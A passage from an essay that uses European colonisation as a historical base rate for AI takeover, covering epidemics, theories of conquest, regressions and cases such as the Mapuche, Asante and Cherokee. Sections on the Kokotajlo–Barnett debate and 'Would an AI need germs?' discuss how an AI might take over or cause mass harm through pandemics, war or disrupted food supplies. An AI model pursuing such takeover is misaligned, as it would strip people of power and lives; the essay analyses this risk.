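Much better data come from Amazonia, where many peoples had their first sustained contact with outsiders in the twentieth century. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015) collected reports of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008 in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*. Death rates averaged 25% of the population a year, but ranged from under 1% to 97%. Measles, influenza and malaria caused three quarters of the epidemics, and all three had similar death rates.

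Small groups can suffer virgin-soil epidemics repeatedly. Measles spreads through a village so fast that it runs out of people to infect and disappears. If it stays away until the survivors have died, nobody in the village is immune when it returns.

Epidemics became less deadly the longer a society had been in contact with outsiders. The curve that Walker and colleagues fitted to the data is:

*m* = 0.26 × *e*^(−0.036*t*)

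Here *m* is the share of the population that dies in a year and *t* is the number of years since peaceful contact. The curve gives 26% at contact, 13% after 20 years and less than 1% after a century. Time since contact explains only about a fifth of the variation in death rates between epidemics.

Medical care affected how many people died after contact. When a band of Northern Ache made contact in Paraguay in 1978, missionaries and anthropologists fed the sick and gave them antibiotics for pneumonia, and only one of the 25 people died. At another Ache community, missionaries had provided care for a year, but many people died when the missionaries went on holiday. Walker and colleagues conclude that round-the-clock treatment and extra food, kept up for long enough, can reduce deaths almost to zero. One of them, the anthropologist Kim Hill, was present within weeks of several first contacts.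 Lack of previous exposure therefore doesn't make mass death inevitable today. Sixteenth-century colonists had no antibiotics or vaccines, so they could not have prevented nearly as many deaths even if they had tried.

*Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014) uses censuses of Brazil's 238 surviving contacted societies to track their populations after contact. Where the records covered the crash, three quarters of the populations had fallen by more than 80%. Most were growing again within ten years, at about 4% a year. At that rate, a population that has lost 80% of its people regains its original size in about 41 years.

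This is a hopeful result, but the sample includes only societies that survived. About 75% of Brazil's known indigenous societies had already died out. Some of the growth came from groups merging, and the epidemics had mostly spared adults of childbearing age. Still, the contrast with colonial Mexico suggests that a population can recover quickly from a severe epidemic if people have land, food and some safety afterwards.

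### Losing people and losing independence

Europeans had no such help from disease in most of Asia and Africa, where people had lived with smallpox and measles for centuries. In West Africa, the Europeans were the ones who hadn't been exposed. The Globalist's *yellow fever and globalization* explains that yellow fever had long circulated there, and that people who grew up in cold climates had no chance to become immune. Disease delayed European conquest in tropical Africa but did not prevent it.

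These cases show that a society could lose its independence without losing most of its people, and the reverse:

| Place | Did introduced disease cause mass death? | Did it lose its independence? |
|---|---|---|
| Central Mexico | Yes | Yes |
| Tasmania | In part, without smallpox | Yes |
| Bengal | No | Yes |
| Most of tropical Africa | No, with local exceptions | Yes |
| Ethiopia | Indirectly, by killing cattle | Not until 1936 |

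Bengal's famine of 1769–70 may have killed millions, but the East India Company had already taken control of Bengal's taxes. Ethiopia defeated Italy at Adwa in 1896 despite a recent famine that, by some estimates, had killed a third of its population. The famine began after imported cattle brought in rinderpest, a cattle disease, in the late 1880s. It killed most of the country's oxen, which farmers needed for ploughing.

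Of the 109 countries, 90% lost their self-government. Excluding the 26 cases of destruction, the share was 87% (72 of 83). Introduced disease helps to explain most of the destruction, but conquest was almost as common where disease played little part.

### The disease objection to the AI comparison

Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected to Kokotajlo's 2020 essay on the conquistadors. He thought that disease had destroyed the American societies and that Kokotajlo gave too much credit to technology and cunning. He pointed out that Europeans conquered most of Africa only in the late nineteenth century, because Africans had immunity to the same diseases. He thought the useful lesson for AI was about pandemics, a separate risk that did not depend on any precedent of clever conquerors.

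Kokotajlo replied that Albuquerque had won in the Indian Ocean without help from disease. He also argued that even a 90% loss of strength would barely change his conclusion. A force that could have taken over a region 10,000 times its size would instead have taken over one 1,000 times its size, which would still be remarkable.

Barnett answered that a state's power can fall further than its population. A state that loses 90% of its people may also lose its chain of command and its harvest, so it could keep far less than a tenth of its power. Another reader thought this was the main disagreement, and summarized Kokotajlo as equating a 90% loss of people with a 90% loss of power, and Barnett's view as implying a loss of power of 99.9% or more.

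Kokotajlo at first added the caveat that such takeovers were possible "in times of chaos & disruption, at least". He later withdrew it, writing that he had read three giant history books and that "my original claims were correct".

Both men had begun with a figure of 90%, but far fewer of Mexico's people than that had died by 1521. Smallpox killed Cortés's allies as well as his enemies, and he had won over Tlaxcala and taken Moctezuma hostage before the epidemic began. Kokotajlo recognised the error later in the exchange and compared the death toll with that of the Black Death. He predicted, without having checked, that small groups of outsiders had rarely taken over European states in the turmoil after it.

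Kokotajlo should still have kept the caveat for the Americas. Smallpox killed the ruler who had beaten Cortés. It also killed rulers elsewhere, which let Cortés choose their successors. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in the 1520s, which led to the civil war that Pizarro exploited. One of the three books seems to have been William Prescott's history of the conquests, written in the 1840s, long before historians took these epidemics seriously. Keeping the caveat would have weakened Kokotajlo's argument only slightly, because civil wars are common without epidemics and the caveat doesn't apply to Albuquerque.

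### Would an AI need germs?

The disease objection does little to weaken the historical case for predicting an AI takeover that leaves people alive, because most of the societies that lost their independence kept most of their people. It matters much more for predictions of extinction or mass death. The base rate for destruction is 24% (26 of 109 countries). If none of the 25 American cases would have happened without introduced disease, the rate falls to about 1%. If war, forced labour and loss of land would have destroyed 12 of them anyway, the rate is 12%. Historians can't say which figure is closer to the truth. On a list of peoples rather than countries, several cases would remain, including the Tasmanians.

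One reply is that an AI system could cause harm on the same scale in other ways. Barnett and Kokotajlo both thought it worth considering how AI might cause a pandemic. An AI system might also start a war, disrupt food supplies or take resources that people need, as settlers took hunting grounds.

It is reasonable to worry that AI could cause as much harm as an epidemic, but the smallpox deaths are not evidence that it will. Smallpox spread through Mexico without anyone planning it, and it could have done the same if the Spaniards had come only to trade. Harm from AI would depend on the system's goals, its capabilities and how far people relied on it. If epidemic deaths are excluded from the base rate because AI has no germs, they can't be added back to account for other harms AI might cause, and the chance of those harms has to be estimated separately.

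Unlike the Aztecs, people today also have vaccines and understand how infections spread. The Amazonian cases suggest that this could save a great many lives, but that the protection could disappear quickly if an AI system disrupted hospitals and food supplies during an epidemic.

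## Why did some societies fall early, some late and some never?

The Incas had cities, tax officials and a large army, but they lost their capital to Spain in 1533. Their southern neighbours, the Mapuche, had no state and stayed independent for another 350 years. The Asante kingdom, in what is now Ghana, beat a British force in 1824 but could not stop another from burning its capital in 1874, while Japan escaped conquest.

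Four explanations of such differences have been especially influential. Jared Diamond traces them to geography and the early start of farming in Eurasia. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson stress the diseases that killed European settlers. Philip Hoffman, an economic historian, thinks that centuries of war among European rulers gave them better weapons than anyone else. The political scientist J. C. Sharman denies that Europeans had much military superiority on land in Asia or Africa before the nineteenth century. Their arguments lead to different expectations:

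| Explanation | Who should fall first | Who should hold out longest |
|---|---|---|
| Early farming (Diamond) | Peoples with little or no farming | Old farming civilisations |
| Settler disease (Acemoglu and colleagues) | Places where Europeans stayed healthy | Places with deadly fevers |
| War among rivals (Hoffman) | Peoples without guns | States that often fought gunpowder wars of their own |
| No early superiority on land (Sharman) | Islands, ports and societies weakened by epidemics | Strong land powers, until Europe industrialised |

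### Early farming

Diamond's explanation in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* starts with wild plants and animals. By his count, 13 of the 14 large mammals that people domesticated in ancient times came from Eurasia. Farming and herding supported denser populations, and the surplus fed soldiers, smiths, scribes and officials. Eurasia also stretches mainly from east to west, so a crop could spread a long way without leaving the climate that suited it. In the Americas and Africa, crops had to cross deserts and tropics.

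Diamond's argument about the continents' shape has held up only in part. In *Geography is not destiny*, Chira, Gray and Botero (2024) found that societies in similar environments are more likely to share cultural traits, as he supposed, but that Eurasia is not significantly more uniform ecologically than other continents. This doesn't undermine his argument about domesticable species, which his book relies on more.

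Diamond's theory is much better at explaining why Spain invaded Peru than why Britain ruled India, where farming and states were very old. In *Jared Diamond Talk*, a lecture published by Edge, he acknowledged that he had said little about the differences between China, India, the Near East and Europe. His book suggests that mountains and a broken coastline kept Europe divided into competing states, while China usually had a single government that could end ocean voyages for everyone. Critics, including the geographer James Blaut, accused Diamond of environmental determinism. That criticism is fair for individual conquests, since domesticable animals don't explain why Tlaxcala renewed its alliance with Cortés, but it is less damaging to a theory about averages over thousands of years.

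### Settler mortality and institutions

In *The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development* (2001), Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson traced differences in wealth among former colonies to the institutions Europeans set up there. They argued that Europeans settled in large numbers where they could survive, and created courts and property rights for themselves. Where newcomers usually died, a few officials and traders set up institutions for extracting wealth, which later governments inherited.

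"The Colonial Origins of Comparative Development" estimates how deadly each colony was for European settlers from historical death rates, mostly among soldiers. The annual rate was about 9 deaths per thousand in New Zealand, 49 in India, 483 in Sierra Leone and 2,000 in Nigeria. The rate could exceed 1,000 because soldiers who died were replaced, and replacements also died within the year.

In 2012 the economist David Albouy challenged these numbers. He pointed out that 36 of the 64 countries had been assigned death rates from elsewhere. The data also mixed soldiers in barracks with labourers, bishops and soldiers on campaign, who died much faster. After he corrected for these problems, the link between mortality and institutions was too weak to support the original estimates. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson replied that he had discarded too much good evidence, and that their result held if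 they capped the extreme rates at 250 per thousand.

The dispute casts doubt on how much we can learn about incomes today from settler mortality. It matters less for the history of conquest, where a rough ranking of places by mortality is enough, and nobody doubts that West Africa was far deadlier for Europeans than New Zealand. But because the sample contains only former colonies, it can't show why some societies escaped colonization.

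Easterly and Levine (2016), in *The European Origins of Economic Development*, found no evidence that small European settlements left countries poorer. They suggest that the skills and technology the settlers brought outweighed any harm from extractive institutions. But national income is a poor guide to what happened to the people already there. Ertan and colleagues warn that the benefits may have gone mainly to the descendants of colonisers and other European settlers. Tasmania and New Zealand were among the healthiest places for Europeans to settle, which put the existing inhabitants in more danger because settlers wanted their land.

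### Hoffman's tournament

Most major Asian powers had guns by the sixteenth century. Hoffman opens *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) by asking why the Chinese, Japanese, Ottomans or South Asians did not use them to take over the world. He answers with a model of war as a tournament.

Two rulers decide whether to fight over a prize, such as territory or glory. A ruler who fights pays a fixed cost for having an army and a tax system. He then chooses how much force to raise, and each unit costs him more if he has trouble collecting taxes or borrowing. His chance of winning equals his share of the combined force. Both rulers keep adding force until another unit would cost more than the extra chance of victory is worth.

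Let *c*₁ be the cost of a unit of force to the ruler who can raise it more cheaply, and *c*₂ the cost to his rival. Both will fight only if:

prize ÷ fixed cost ≥ (1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)²

If they do fight, the total force they raise is the prize divided by *c*₁ + *c*₂. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 10 and the stronger ruler pays 1 for each unit of force. The prize is then ten times the fixed cost:

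| Rival's cost per unit | Prize ÷ fixed cost must be at least | Do they fight? | Total force raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 50 |
| 2 | 9 | Yes, but the rival barely gains | 33 |
| 3 | 16 | No | None |

Evenly matched rulers therefore fight more and spend more on war. In the model, each unit of spending is another chance to discover a better weapon or tactic. Rulers copy the best discovery and build on it in the next war. A dominant power learns little about war because nobody dares to fight it.

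The learning also depends on whom a ruler is fighting. Hoffman calculates that China fought foreign wars in 56% of the years from 1500 to 1799, slightly more than France, but in only 3% if wars against nomads are excluded. Early guns were of limited use against mounted archers on the steppe. Japan stopped fighting major wars after unification around 1600. Indian rulers fought each other constantly with guns but found it harder to raise money. Hoffman estimates that in France, meanwhile, an infantryman's effective rate of fire rose at least sixfold between 1600 and 1750.

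The model is better at explaining how one region gets ahead than which other societies fall. Ethiopia had not gone through 300 years of European wars, but Menelik was able to buy rifles. The model also can't explain why allies were so important in Mexico, where only a small part of the fighting force had guns.

### How superior were European armies?

Sharman argues that Hoffman and many others start from a false picture of early European expansion. In his article *Myths of military revolution*, he points out that the innovations that changed war in Europe were absent from European expeditions overseas. Lines of musketeers firing in volleys, protected by pikemen, hardly ever fought in Asia, Africa or the Americas, and the expeditions were tiny compared with European armies. Sharman thinks that before the Industrial Revolution, Europeans expanded by finding local allies and, above all, deferring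 to rulers they could not defeat. The publisher's summary of his 2019 book, *Empires of the Weak*, also lists disease in the Americas and European strength at sea as causes.

In its war with the Mughal Empire from 1686 to 1690, the East India Company attacked Mughal shipping to get better trading terms. Mughal forces took most of Bombay, and the Company had to beg the emperor Aurangzeb's pardon and pay a fine. In the 1690s the Rozvi kingdom drove the Portuguese off the Zimbabwean plateau. Ships gave Europeans control of many harbours, and Subrahmanyam and Parker (2008) argue that the artillery fortress was the one European military advantage that worked everywhere. Even a fortress could fall if the attacker had enough men and time. The Chinese commander Zheng Chenggong, known in Europe as Koxinga, starved out the main Dutch fort on Taiwan in a nine-month siege that ended in 1662.

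Eighteenth-century India is a much harder case for Sharman's argument. As StrategyPage complains, he does not properly explain how Britain built a large land empire there before industrialisation could have helped much. Hoffman's emphasis on cheap finance and practice at war fits the East India Company's rise well, although most of its soldiers were Indian.

For most of Asia and Africa, the dates support Sharman. All 25 American countries in the list of 111 became colonies before 1842, but only about a dozen of the 62 colonised countries in Asia and Africa did. History News Network's *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, an interview with Hoffman, says that Europeans conquered 84% of the globe between 1492 and 1914. In *The Tools of Empire* (1981), the historian Daniel Headrick also gave 84% for 1914, but as the share of land that Europeans occupied or controlled, which seems to include Europe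 itself. He put the share in 1800 at 35%, so on his figures more than half of the 1914 total came under European control after 1800.

### What the regressions found

Ertan and colleagues tested some of these ideas statistically. For each of their 111 countries, they recorded when people began to rely on farming, how long the area had been under organised states, and which technologies people used in 1500, including writing, ploughs, firearms and steel. They measured sailing distance from Camaret-sur-Mer, a port in north-western France, by the routes ships took before the Suez and Panama canals opened. They also included any overland journey, distance from the equator and how well the local environment suited malaria.

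The averages show a clear pattern. The table uses the working paper's groups, which differ by one country from its list:

| | Colonised before 1842 | Colonised in 1842 or later | Never colonised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years since farming began | 3,050 | 4,090 | 6,960 |
| State history index, from 0 to 1 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Technology index for 1500, from 0 to 1 | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.64 |

The regressions estimate the effect of each factor while holding the others constant:

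| Factor | Chance of becoming a colony | Date, if colonised |
|---|---|---|
| Older farming, older states or better technology in 1500 | Lower | Later |
| Longer voyage from Europe | Lower | Later |
| Longer journey overland | Lower | No clear effect |
| Further from the equator | Lower | Later |
| More malaria | No clear effect | Later |

When the analysis uses farming as its only measure of early development, each extra thousand years of farming cuts the odds of colonisation by about 30%. A given distance over land reduced the chance of colonisation 11 to 16 times as much as the same distance by sea, which is close to some estimates of how many times more land transport cost than sea transport before railways. The malaria result supports the idea that disease delayed Europeans, but it is not evidence that disease kept any country independent permanently.

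The working paper reports how well its models fit as a pseudo *R*², which is 0 for a model no better than the overall average and 1 for perfect prediction. That is hard to picture, so the last column below converts it into the probability that each model typically gave to what actually happened (a geometric mean, using the standard definition of pseudo *R*²):

| Information used | Pseudo *R*² | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
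|---|---|---|
| Only the overall share colonised | 0 | 63% |
| Early development | 0.25 | 71% |
| Geography and malaria | 0.51 | 80% |
| All of these | 0.56 | 82% |

Early development seems to explain about a quarter of the outcome when it is the only variable in the model. Adding it to a model that already includes geography and malaria raises the pseudo *R*² by only 0.05, because the factors overlap. Still, in the published version of the study, Ertan and colleagues report that the effect of early development holds under other measures and methods, while the effects of distance, disease and latitude depend more on which countries are in the sample.

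The Middle East is the main exception to the farming theory. People there began farming earlier than anywhere else, but Britain and France still took over the Ottomans' Arab provinces. Leaving out the region's five present-day countries raises the pseudo *R*² of a model that uses only early development from 0.25 to 0.45.

The full model explains 46% of the variation in the date of colonisation. Within Asia and Africa it explains 39%, and early development alone explains only 7%. Early development therefore appears to affect timing largely because of the contrast between those continents and the Americas, where colonisation came early and epidemics were also much worse.

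### What 111 countries can show

The regressions are good evidence that the outcomes were not random, but weaker evidence about what caused them, because neighbouring countries often share a climate, a history and a conqueror.

A bigger problem is that so few countries escaped. Excluding the nine that Russia or Japan ruled, only ten did, far too few to reliably separate the effects of the model's eight explanatory variables. Distance from France is also a poor measure of safety for Kazakhstan or Korea, whose conquerors were their neighbors. Leaving out the seven countries that Russia ruled lowers the full model's pseudo *R*² only from 0.56 to 0.50, but Korea and Taiwan are still counted as having escaped.

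None of the variables records what the colonisers wanted, whether the local ruler had allies or what weapons each side had when they fought. A technology score for 1500 is weak evidence about a war in 1890. Individual cases are better evidence on these points.

### The Mapuche, 1541–1883

Pedro de Valdivia founded Santiago in 1541, but Spain never held most of Mapuche territory for long. A theory based on early development would predict that the Mapuche would fall quickly. They farmed, but they had no cities, writing, steel or central government. Their country also had a mild climate that suited European settlers.

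Valdivia built towns and forts in the south in the early 1550s and forced local people to work in gold washings. Lautaro, a young Mapuche who had spent several years as Valdivia's groom, escaped with a good knowledge of Spanish horses and tactics. In December 1553 he sent fresh groups of warriors against Valdivia's men, one after another, until the Spanish horses were exhausted, and the Mapuche killed Valdivia. The Mapuche soon had large herds of horses and their own cavalry.

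In 1598 the Mapuche killed another Spanish governor at Curalaba, and over the next six years they destroyed seven towns south of the Biobío River or forced the Spaniards to abandon them. Spain then had to keep a standing army in Chile, which it paid for with silver from Peru. At a meeting at Quilín in 1641, Spanish officials accepted the river as the frontier. Raids and wars continued, but so did trade and formal meetings between the two sides.

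The Mapuche's lack of a state helped them resist Spain, as it helped other peoples at the edges of the Spanish empire, because a chief who made peace could not bind the others. Epidemics killed a great many Mapuche in the sixteenth century, but the survivors had no single chain of command that could collapse. Spain also had little reason to keep fighting after it lost the southern gold washings, since the war cost more than the land was worth to it.

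That changed after Chile became independent. The republic was much closer than Spain, it wanted wheat land, and it worried about foreign interest in the south after a French lawyer declared himself king of the Mapuche in 1860. From 1861 its army advanced the frontier with lines of forts, and later with telegraphs, railways and breech-loading rifles, which soldiers could load quickly without standing up. The army defeated the last general uprising in 1881 and completed the occupation in 1883. The government then confined the Mapuche to reserves on roughly a twentieth of their former land.

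### The Scramble for Africa

Europeans had traded on the African coast for four centuries, but in the 1870s they controlled only about a tenth of the continent. By 1914 they controlled about nine tenths. African societies had not become less developed in the meantime, so most of the explanation must be changes on the European side.

Disease had been a serious obstacle. In 1832 Macgregor Laird took two steamers up the Niger with 48 Europeans, and only nine came home. In 1854 the European crew of another steamer took quinine to prevent malaria, and none of them died in almost four months on the river. Steamers also let Europeans carry heavy guns and supplies far inland on the Niger, the Congo and the Nile.

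The wars between Britain and the Asante make a useful comparison because the opponents stayed the same while the technology changed:

| | 1824 | 1874 |
|---|---|---|
| British side | A small force, mostly local allies | About 2,500 British troops, with African and West Indian units |
| Main British firearm | Muzzle-loading musket | Snider breech-loading rifle |
| Protection from malaria | Little | Quinine, and a campaign of about two months in the dry season |
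| Result | The British ran out of ammunition and the governor died | The British burned Kumasi, the Asante capital |

Britain also sent a larger army the second time, so the rifle was only part of the reason for its success. The Asante still fought mainly with muskets. By the 1890s the gap in weapons was much wider. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and river gunboats killed about 11,000 Sudanese soldiers and lost 48 men.

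Some historians have played down quinine, because several armies used it badly and lost large numbers of men to fever, as the French did in Madagascar. African recruits did much of the Europeans' fighting and were less vulnerable to local diseases. This supports Sharman's point about local help, even for the period when Europeans had their largest advantage in weapons.

Better-organised African states did not reliably last longer. In northern Nigeria, a British-led force took Kano and Sokoto, the two main cities of the Sokoto Caliphate, within six weeks in early 1903. Britain then governed through the caliphate's emirs and tax collectors. The Igbo of south-eastern Nigeria mostly lived in self-governing villages, and British patrols were still fighting some of them more than a decade after the main campaign there in 1901–02. Samori Ture, who built a state in West Africa, held off France for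 about 16 years by retreating eastward. His blacksmiths copied French repeating rifles by hand but could not match the output of French factories.

### The gap, the state, distance and motive

A larger technological gap made conquest easier, so weaker motives were enough to prompt it. Britain and France had many reasons for taking African land in the 1880s, including trade, missionary pressure, prestige and fear that a rival would take it first. Few of these would have justified an expedition that lost 39 of its 48 men. The gap at first contact was a poor predictor of the eventual outcome. The Asante and the Mapuche could both withstand the Europeans they first met, but later lost to much better-equipped armies.

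State organisation helped most when the technological gap was small enough for a government to close, as Japan's did. If the state lost anyway, its capital, officials and taxes made the country easier for the conqueror to rule. In the regressions, older states were less likely to become colonies, which reflects the first effect. The regressions can't detect the second because they count both the Inca Empire, which fell suddenly, and the Mapuche, whom Spain long failed to conquer, as colonised at about the same time.

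Distance delayed conquest, but less so after steamships and railways arrived. It also did not protect societies from a strong power that emerged nearby. The Chilean republic conquered the Mapuche, which Spain had failed to do, partly because its soldiers, settlers and supplies did not have to cross an ocean.

Motive is the hardest factor to measure. *Land productivity and colonization* found that the productivity of a country's land affected when Western Europeans colonised it, which suggests that they weighed what they stood to gain. Central Arabia offered very little. Britain made agreements with coastal rulers and mostly left the interior alone, and Saudi Arabia is one of the few countries in the data that no European power ever ruled. Geologists found large amounts of oil there in 1938, by which time Britain was no longer looking for new colonies.

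## Did treaties and humanitarian movements protect weaker societies?

In November 1542 Charles V, who ruled Spain and its empire, issued laws that banned enslaving Indians in his American colonies. Settlers in Peru rebelled, and in January 1546 they killed the viceroy who had come to enforce the laws. The stronger side did not always have a single motive. Friars, missionaries, judges and members of parliament tried to restrain colonists, and sometimes a government backed them. Their campaigns saved some lives and ended some abuses, but before the twentieth century they rarely stopped a conquest that settlers wanted badly.

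### Las Casas and the New Laws

Bartolomé de las Casas was a colonist in Hispaniola and Cuba, where he held an encomienda, a grant that gave a Spaniard the tribute and labour of a group of indigenous people. He gave it up in 1514, became a Dominican friar and spent the next 50 years lobbying the Crown to free the slaves, abolish the encomienda and let friars convert people without soldiers. In 1516 he also suggested importing enslaved Africans to replace indigenous workers, which he later regretted.

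The New Laws of 1542 gave him much of what he asked for. *The New Laws of the Indies, 1542*, in the Internet Modern History Sourcebook, bans new enslavement even as a punishment for rebellion, and sets the death penalty for taking free Indians to the pearl fisheries. It orders judges to free existing slaves unless the owner can show a legal title, which left owners a large loophole. Officials, churches and monasteries had to give up their encomiendas. Settlers were angriest about the ban on new encomiendas and the rule that existing ones would revert to the Crown when their holders died. These rules also served the king, because hereditary encomiendas would have created a colonial nobility that he could not easily control.

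In Peru the viceroy, Blasco Núñez Vela, insisted on enforcing the laws. Gonzalo Pizarro, a half-brother of the conqueror, raised an army and killed him at the Battle of Añaquito. According to the encyclopedia entry *New Laws of 1542*, Charles had already given way in 1545 by letting encomenderos pass their grants on for one more generation, and Mexico's viceroy had avoided a similar revolt by not enforcing the disputed clauses. A new royal envoy then reached Peru with an offer of pardons and the repeal of the protection that had started the war, which helped the Crown recover Peru. Most of Pizarro's army deserted to the envoy in 1548, and he had Pizarro beheaded.

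The ban on slavery stayed in force, but its results were very uneven. The historian Andrés Reséndez describes them in *The Other Slavery*, excerpted in Far Outliers' *Redefining New World Slavery, 1500s* (2025). Colonists in Venezuela kept raiding for slaves and argued that the brand on a person's face proved ownership. In Central America, a judge named Alonso López de Cerrato prosecuted slave takers and freed large numbers of Indian slaves, but his successors reversed some of his policies after he died in 1555. Elsewhere, frontier captains convicted their captives as "rebels" or "criminals" and sold them for terms of up to 20 years.

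The Crown also made exceptions, authorising the enslavement of at least 15 indigenous peoples in the seven decades after 1542, usually after colonists had petitioned for it. Colonists still took fewer slaves than in the 50 years before 1542, so the law probably had some effect. But Mexico's indigenous population continued to decline for another century.

In 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and officials at Valladolid considered whether they were just. Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda, a humanist scholar, argued that the Indians were natural slaves in Aristotle's sense, and that war was a lawful way to stop human sacrifice and prepare people for Christianity. Las Casas replied that the Indians were fully rational and had their own governments. He added that a war to save a few sacrificial victims would kill many more innocent people, and that nobody could be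 converted by force. The judges never issued a joint verdict. Conquest resumed, and in 1573 Philip II told his officials to call it "pacification".

### The British committee of 1837

Thomas Fowell Buxton had led the parliamentary campaign that ended slavery in most of the British Empire. In 1835 he persuaded the House of Commons to set up a Select Committee on Aborigines, a word that then meant the native inhabitants of any colony. The committee heard evidence about southern Africa, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the Pacific, and reported in 1837 that British settlement had brought native peoples dispossession, violence, drink and disease.

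Towards Truth's *Report of the Parliamentary Select Committee on Aboriginal Tribes (British Settlements)* notes that the committee's first proposal was to make the governor and his officials responsible for protecting native people. The committee did not trust settler legislatures to do it. It also advised against frequent treaties between colonial governments and neighbouring tribes, because agreements between such unequal parties tended to cause disputes.

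The campaign had its clearest success in southern Africa, before the report came out. In 1835 the governor of the Cape Colony annexed a large area of Xhosa land after a war. Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary and an ally of Buxton, overruled him. Britain returned the land the next year but annexed it again in 1847.

In south-eastern Australia the government appointed George Augustus Robinson, who had brought in the last Tasmanian bands, as chief protector in 1838. He had four assistants for a district about the size of Great Britain, and they could not stop squatters from taking land. The Aboriginal population there fell from perhaps 10,000 in 1835 to about 2,000 in 1853. The government had abolished the protectorate by then. Courts did occasionally punish colonists for killing Aboriginal people. In December 1838 New South Wales hanged seven colonists for murdering at least 28 Aboriginal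 people at Myall Creek. The verdict caused an outcry among settlers, and few similar convictions followed.

Despite the committee's warning, Britain handed Aboriginal policy to most of the Australian colonies when it granted them self-government in the 1850s. Queensland became a separate colony in 1859, and its Native Police went on killing Aboriginal people for decades. Britain tried to keep some control in Western Australia, whose constitution of 1889 reserved 1% of revenue for Aboriginal welfare, but the colony's parliament repealed this clause in 1897.

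### The Congo reform campaign

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession from 1885. His officials and the companies he licensed forced villagers to gather wild rubber. They took women hostage until the men met their quotas, burned villages that resisted, and, to account for the cartridges they used, sometimes cut off the hands of people they had shot. Nobody took a reliable census before the 1920s, and estimates of the population loss, most of it from disease and hunger, run from about one million to more than ten million.

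E. D. Morel, a clerk at the shipping company that served the Congo, noticed that ships arrived in Antwerp full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mostly guns and ammunition. He concluded that nobody was paying the workers. In 1903 the House of Commons called for action, and the British consul, Roger Casement, travelled upriver to take testimony. Casement and Morel helped found the Congo Reform Association in 1904. Missionaries toured Britain and the United States with photographs of mutilated people.

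The campaigners wanted Leopold to end forced labour and recognise that Congolese people owned the products of their land. They also wanted free trade, which drew Liverpool merchants into the campaign. Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry that was supposed to clear him, but it confirmed most of the charges. Belgium took over the colony in 1908. Britain refused to recognise the transfer until 1913, after Belgium had phased out the rubber tax and opened the country to trade.

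The worst of the rubber violence ended, which makes this the strongest case of a humanitarian campaign changing what happened to large numbers of people. It also helped that collectors had stripped many of the wild vines and Asian plantations were producing cheaper rubber. But Leopold had fought hard to keep his profits, and Belgium would probably not have taken over when it did without foreign pressure. Belgian officials still conscripted Congolese people as porters in the First World War, and from 1917 they made farmers grow cotton and other crops. The Congolese did not regain independence until 1960.

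### The Cherokee, 1785–1838

When the United States won its independence, it had good reason to negotiate with its Indian neighbours. *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights* describes the country in 1784 as broke and without a standing army, while the tribes could still get guns from Europeans. In treaties with the United States in 1785 and 1791, the Cherokee of the southern Appalachians gave up land and received a guarantee of the rest.

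The Cherokee then reformed in ways that resemble defensive modernisation. In the 1820s they adopted a writing system invented by Sequoyah, who was himself Cherokee, wrote a constitution and founded a newspaper. Georgia responded by declaring that its laws applied in Cherokee country. A gold discovery there in 1829 brought thousands of miners. In 1830 Congress passed the Indian Removal Act, which let the president exchange land west of the Mississippi for tribal land in the existing states. Missionaries and women's groups had petitioned against it, and it passed the House by 102 votes to 97.

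The Cherokee sued Georgia, but in 1831 the Supreme Court refused to hear the case because it considered them a "domestic dependent nation" and not a foreign state. Georgia then sentenced a missionary, Samuel Worcester, to four years' hard labour for living among the Cherokee without a state licence. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory.

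Georgia ignored the ruling and kept Worcester in prison until he accepted a pardon in January 1833. President Andrew Jackson wanted the Cherokee to leave and did nothing to help them. He probably never made the famous remark that the chief justice should enforce the decision himself, but it describes his policy fairly well.

In December 1835 a small group of Cherokee, without authority from their government, signed the Treaty of New Echota, which sold the whole Cherokee homeland for $5 million. The principal chief, John Ross, sent Congress a protest with more than 15,000 names. The Senate approved the treaty by 31 votes to 15, just enough for the required two-thirds majority. In 1838 soldiers rounded up the Cherokee who had stayed and sent them west. The usual estimate is that some 4,000 of about 16,000 Cherokee died in the camps and on the journey, although estimates vary.

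The treaties regained some force much later. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress had never abolished the reservation it had promised the neighbouring Muscogee (Creek) Nation in present-day Oklahoma. Oklahoma's courts applied the same reasoning to the Cherokee reservation in 2021, so the state lost the power to prosecute many crimes by Native Americans on both reservations. The Cherokee Nation now has more than 450,000 citizens.

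### Raid or trade

Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, offered an economic explanation of why the United States first bought Indian land and later fought for it. In their model, each side compares what it expects to gain from fighting with what it could get by bargaining. Fighting takes lives and money, so there is usually a price for the land that would leave both sides better off than a war.

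As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to each side and a war would cost each side 20. A tribe with a 50% chance of winning expects 50 − 20 = 30 from war, so it will not sell for less than 30. The settlers also expect 30 from war. If they buy the land, they keep 100 minus the price, so they will pay up to 70.

| Settlers' chance of winning | Lowest price the tribe will accept | Most the settlers will pay if they bear the cost of war | Most they will pay if an army bears it |
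|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 80% | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| 95% | 0 | 25 | 5 |

As the settlers get stronger, they can offer less for the land, and eventually the tribe will accept almost anything to avoid a war. War can break out when the two sides judge their chances differently. Suppose the land is worth 100, fighting would cost each side 20, and the settlers think they have an 80% chance of winning while the tribe thinks the odds are even. The tribe will want at least 30. Settlers who have to do their own fighting will pay up to 40, so the two sides can still agree. If soldiers will fight for them at the taxpayers' expense, the settlers will pay no more than 20, and there is no deal.

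The model therefore predicts more wars once a country has a large standing army. Soldiers may also want war for their own benefit. The Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes Anderson and McChesney's argument that professional soldiers gain from warfare even when it is "a negative-sum act" for everyone else.

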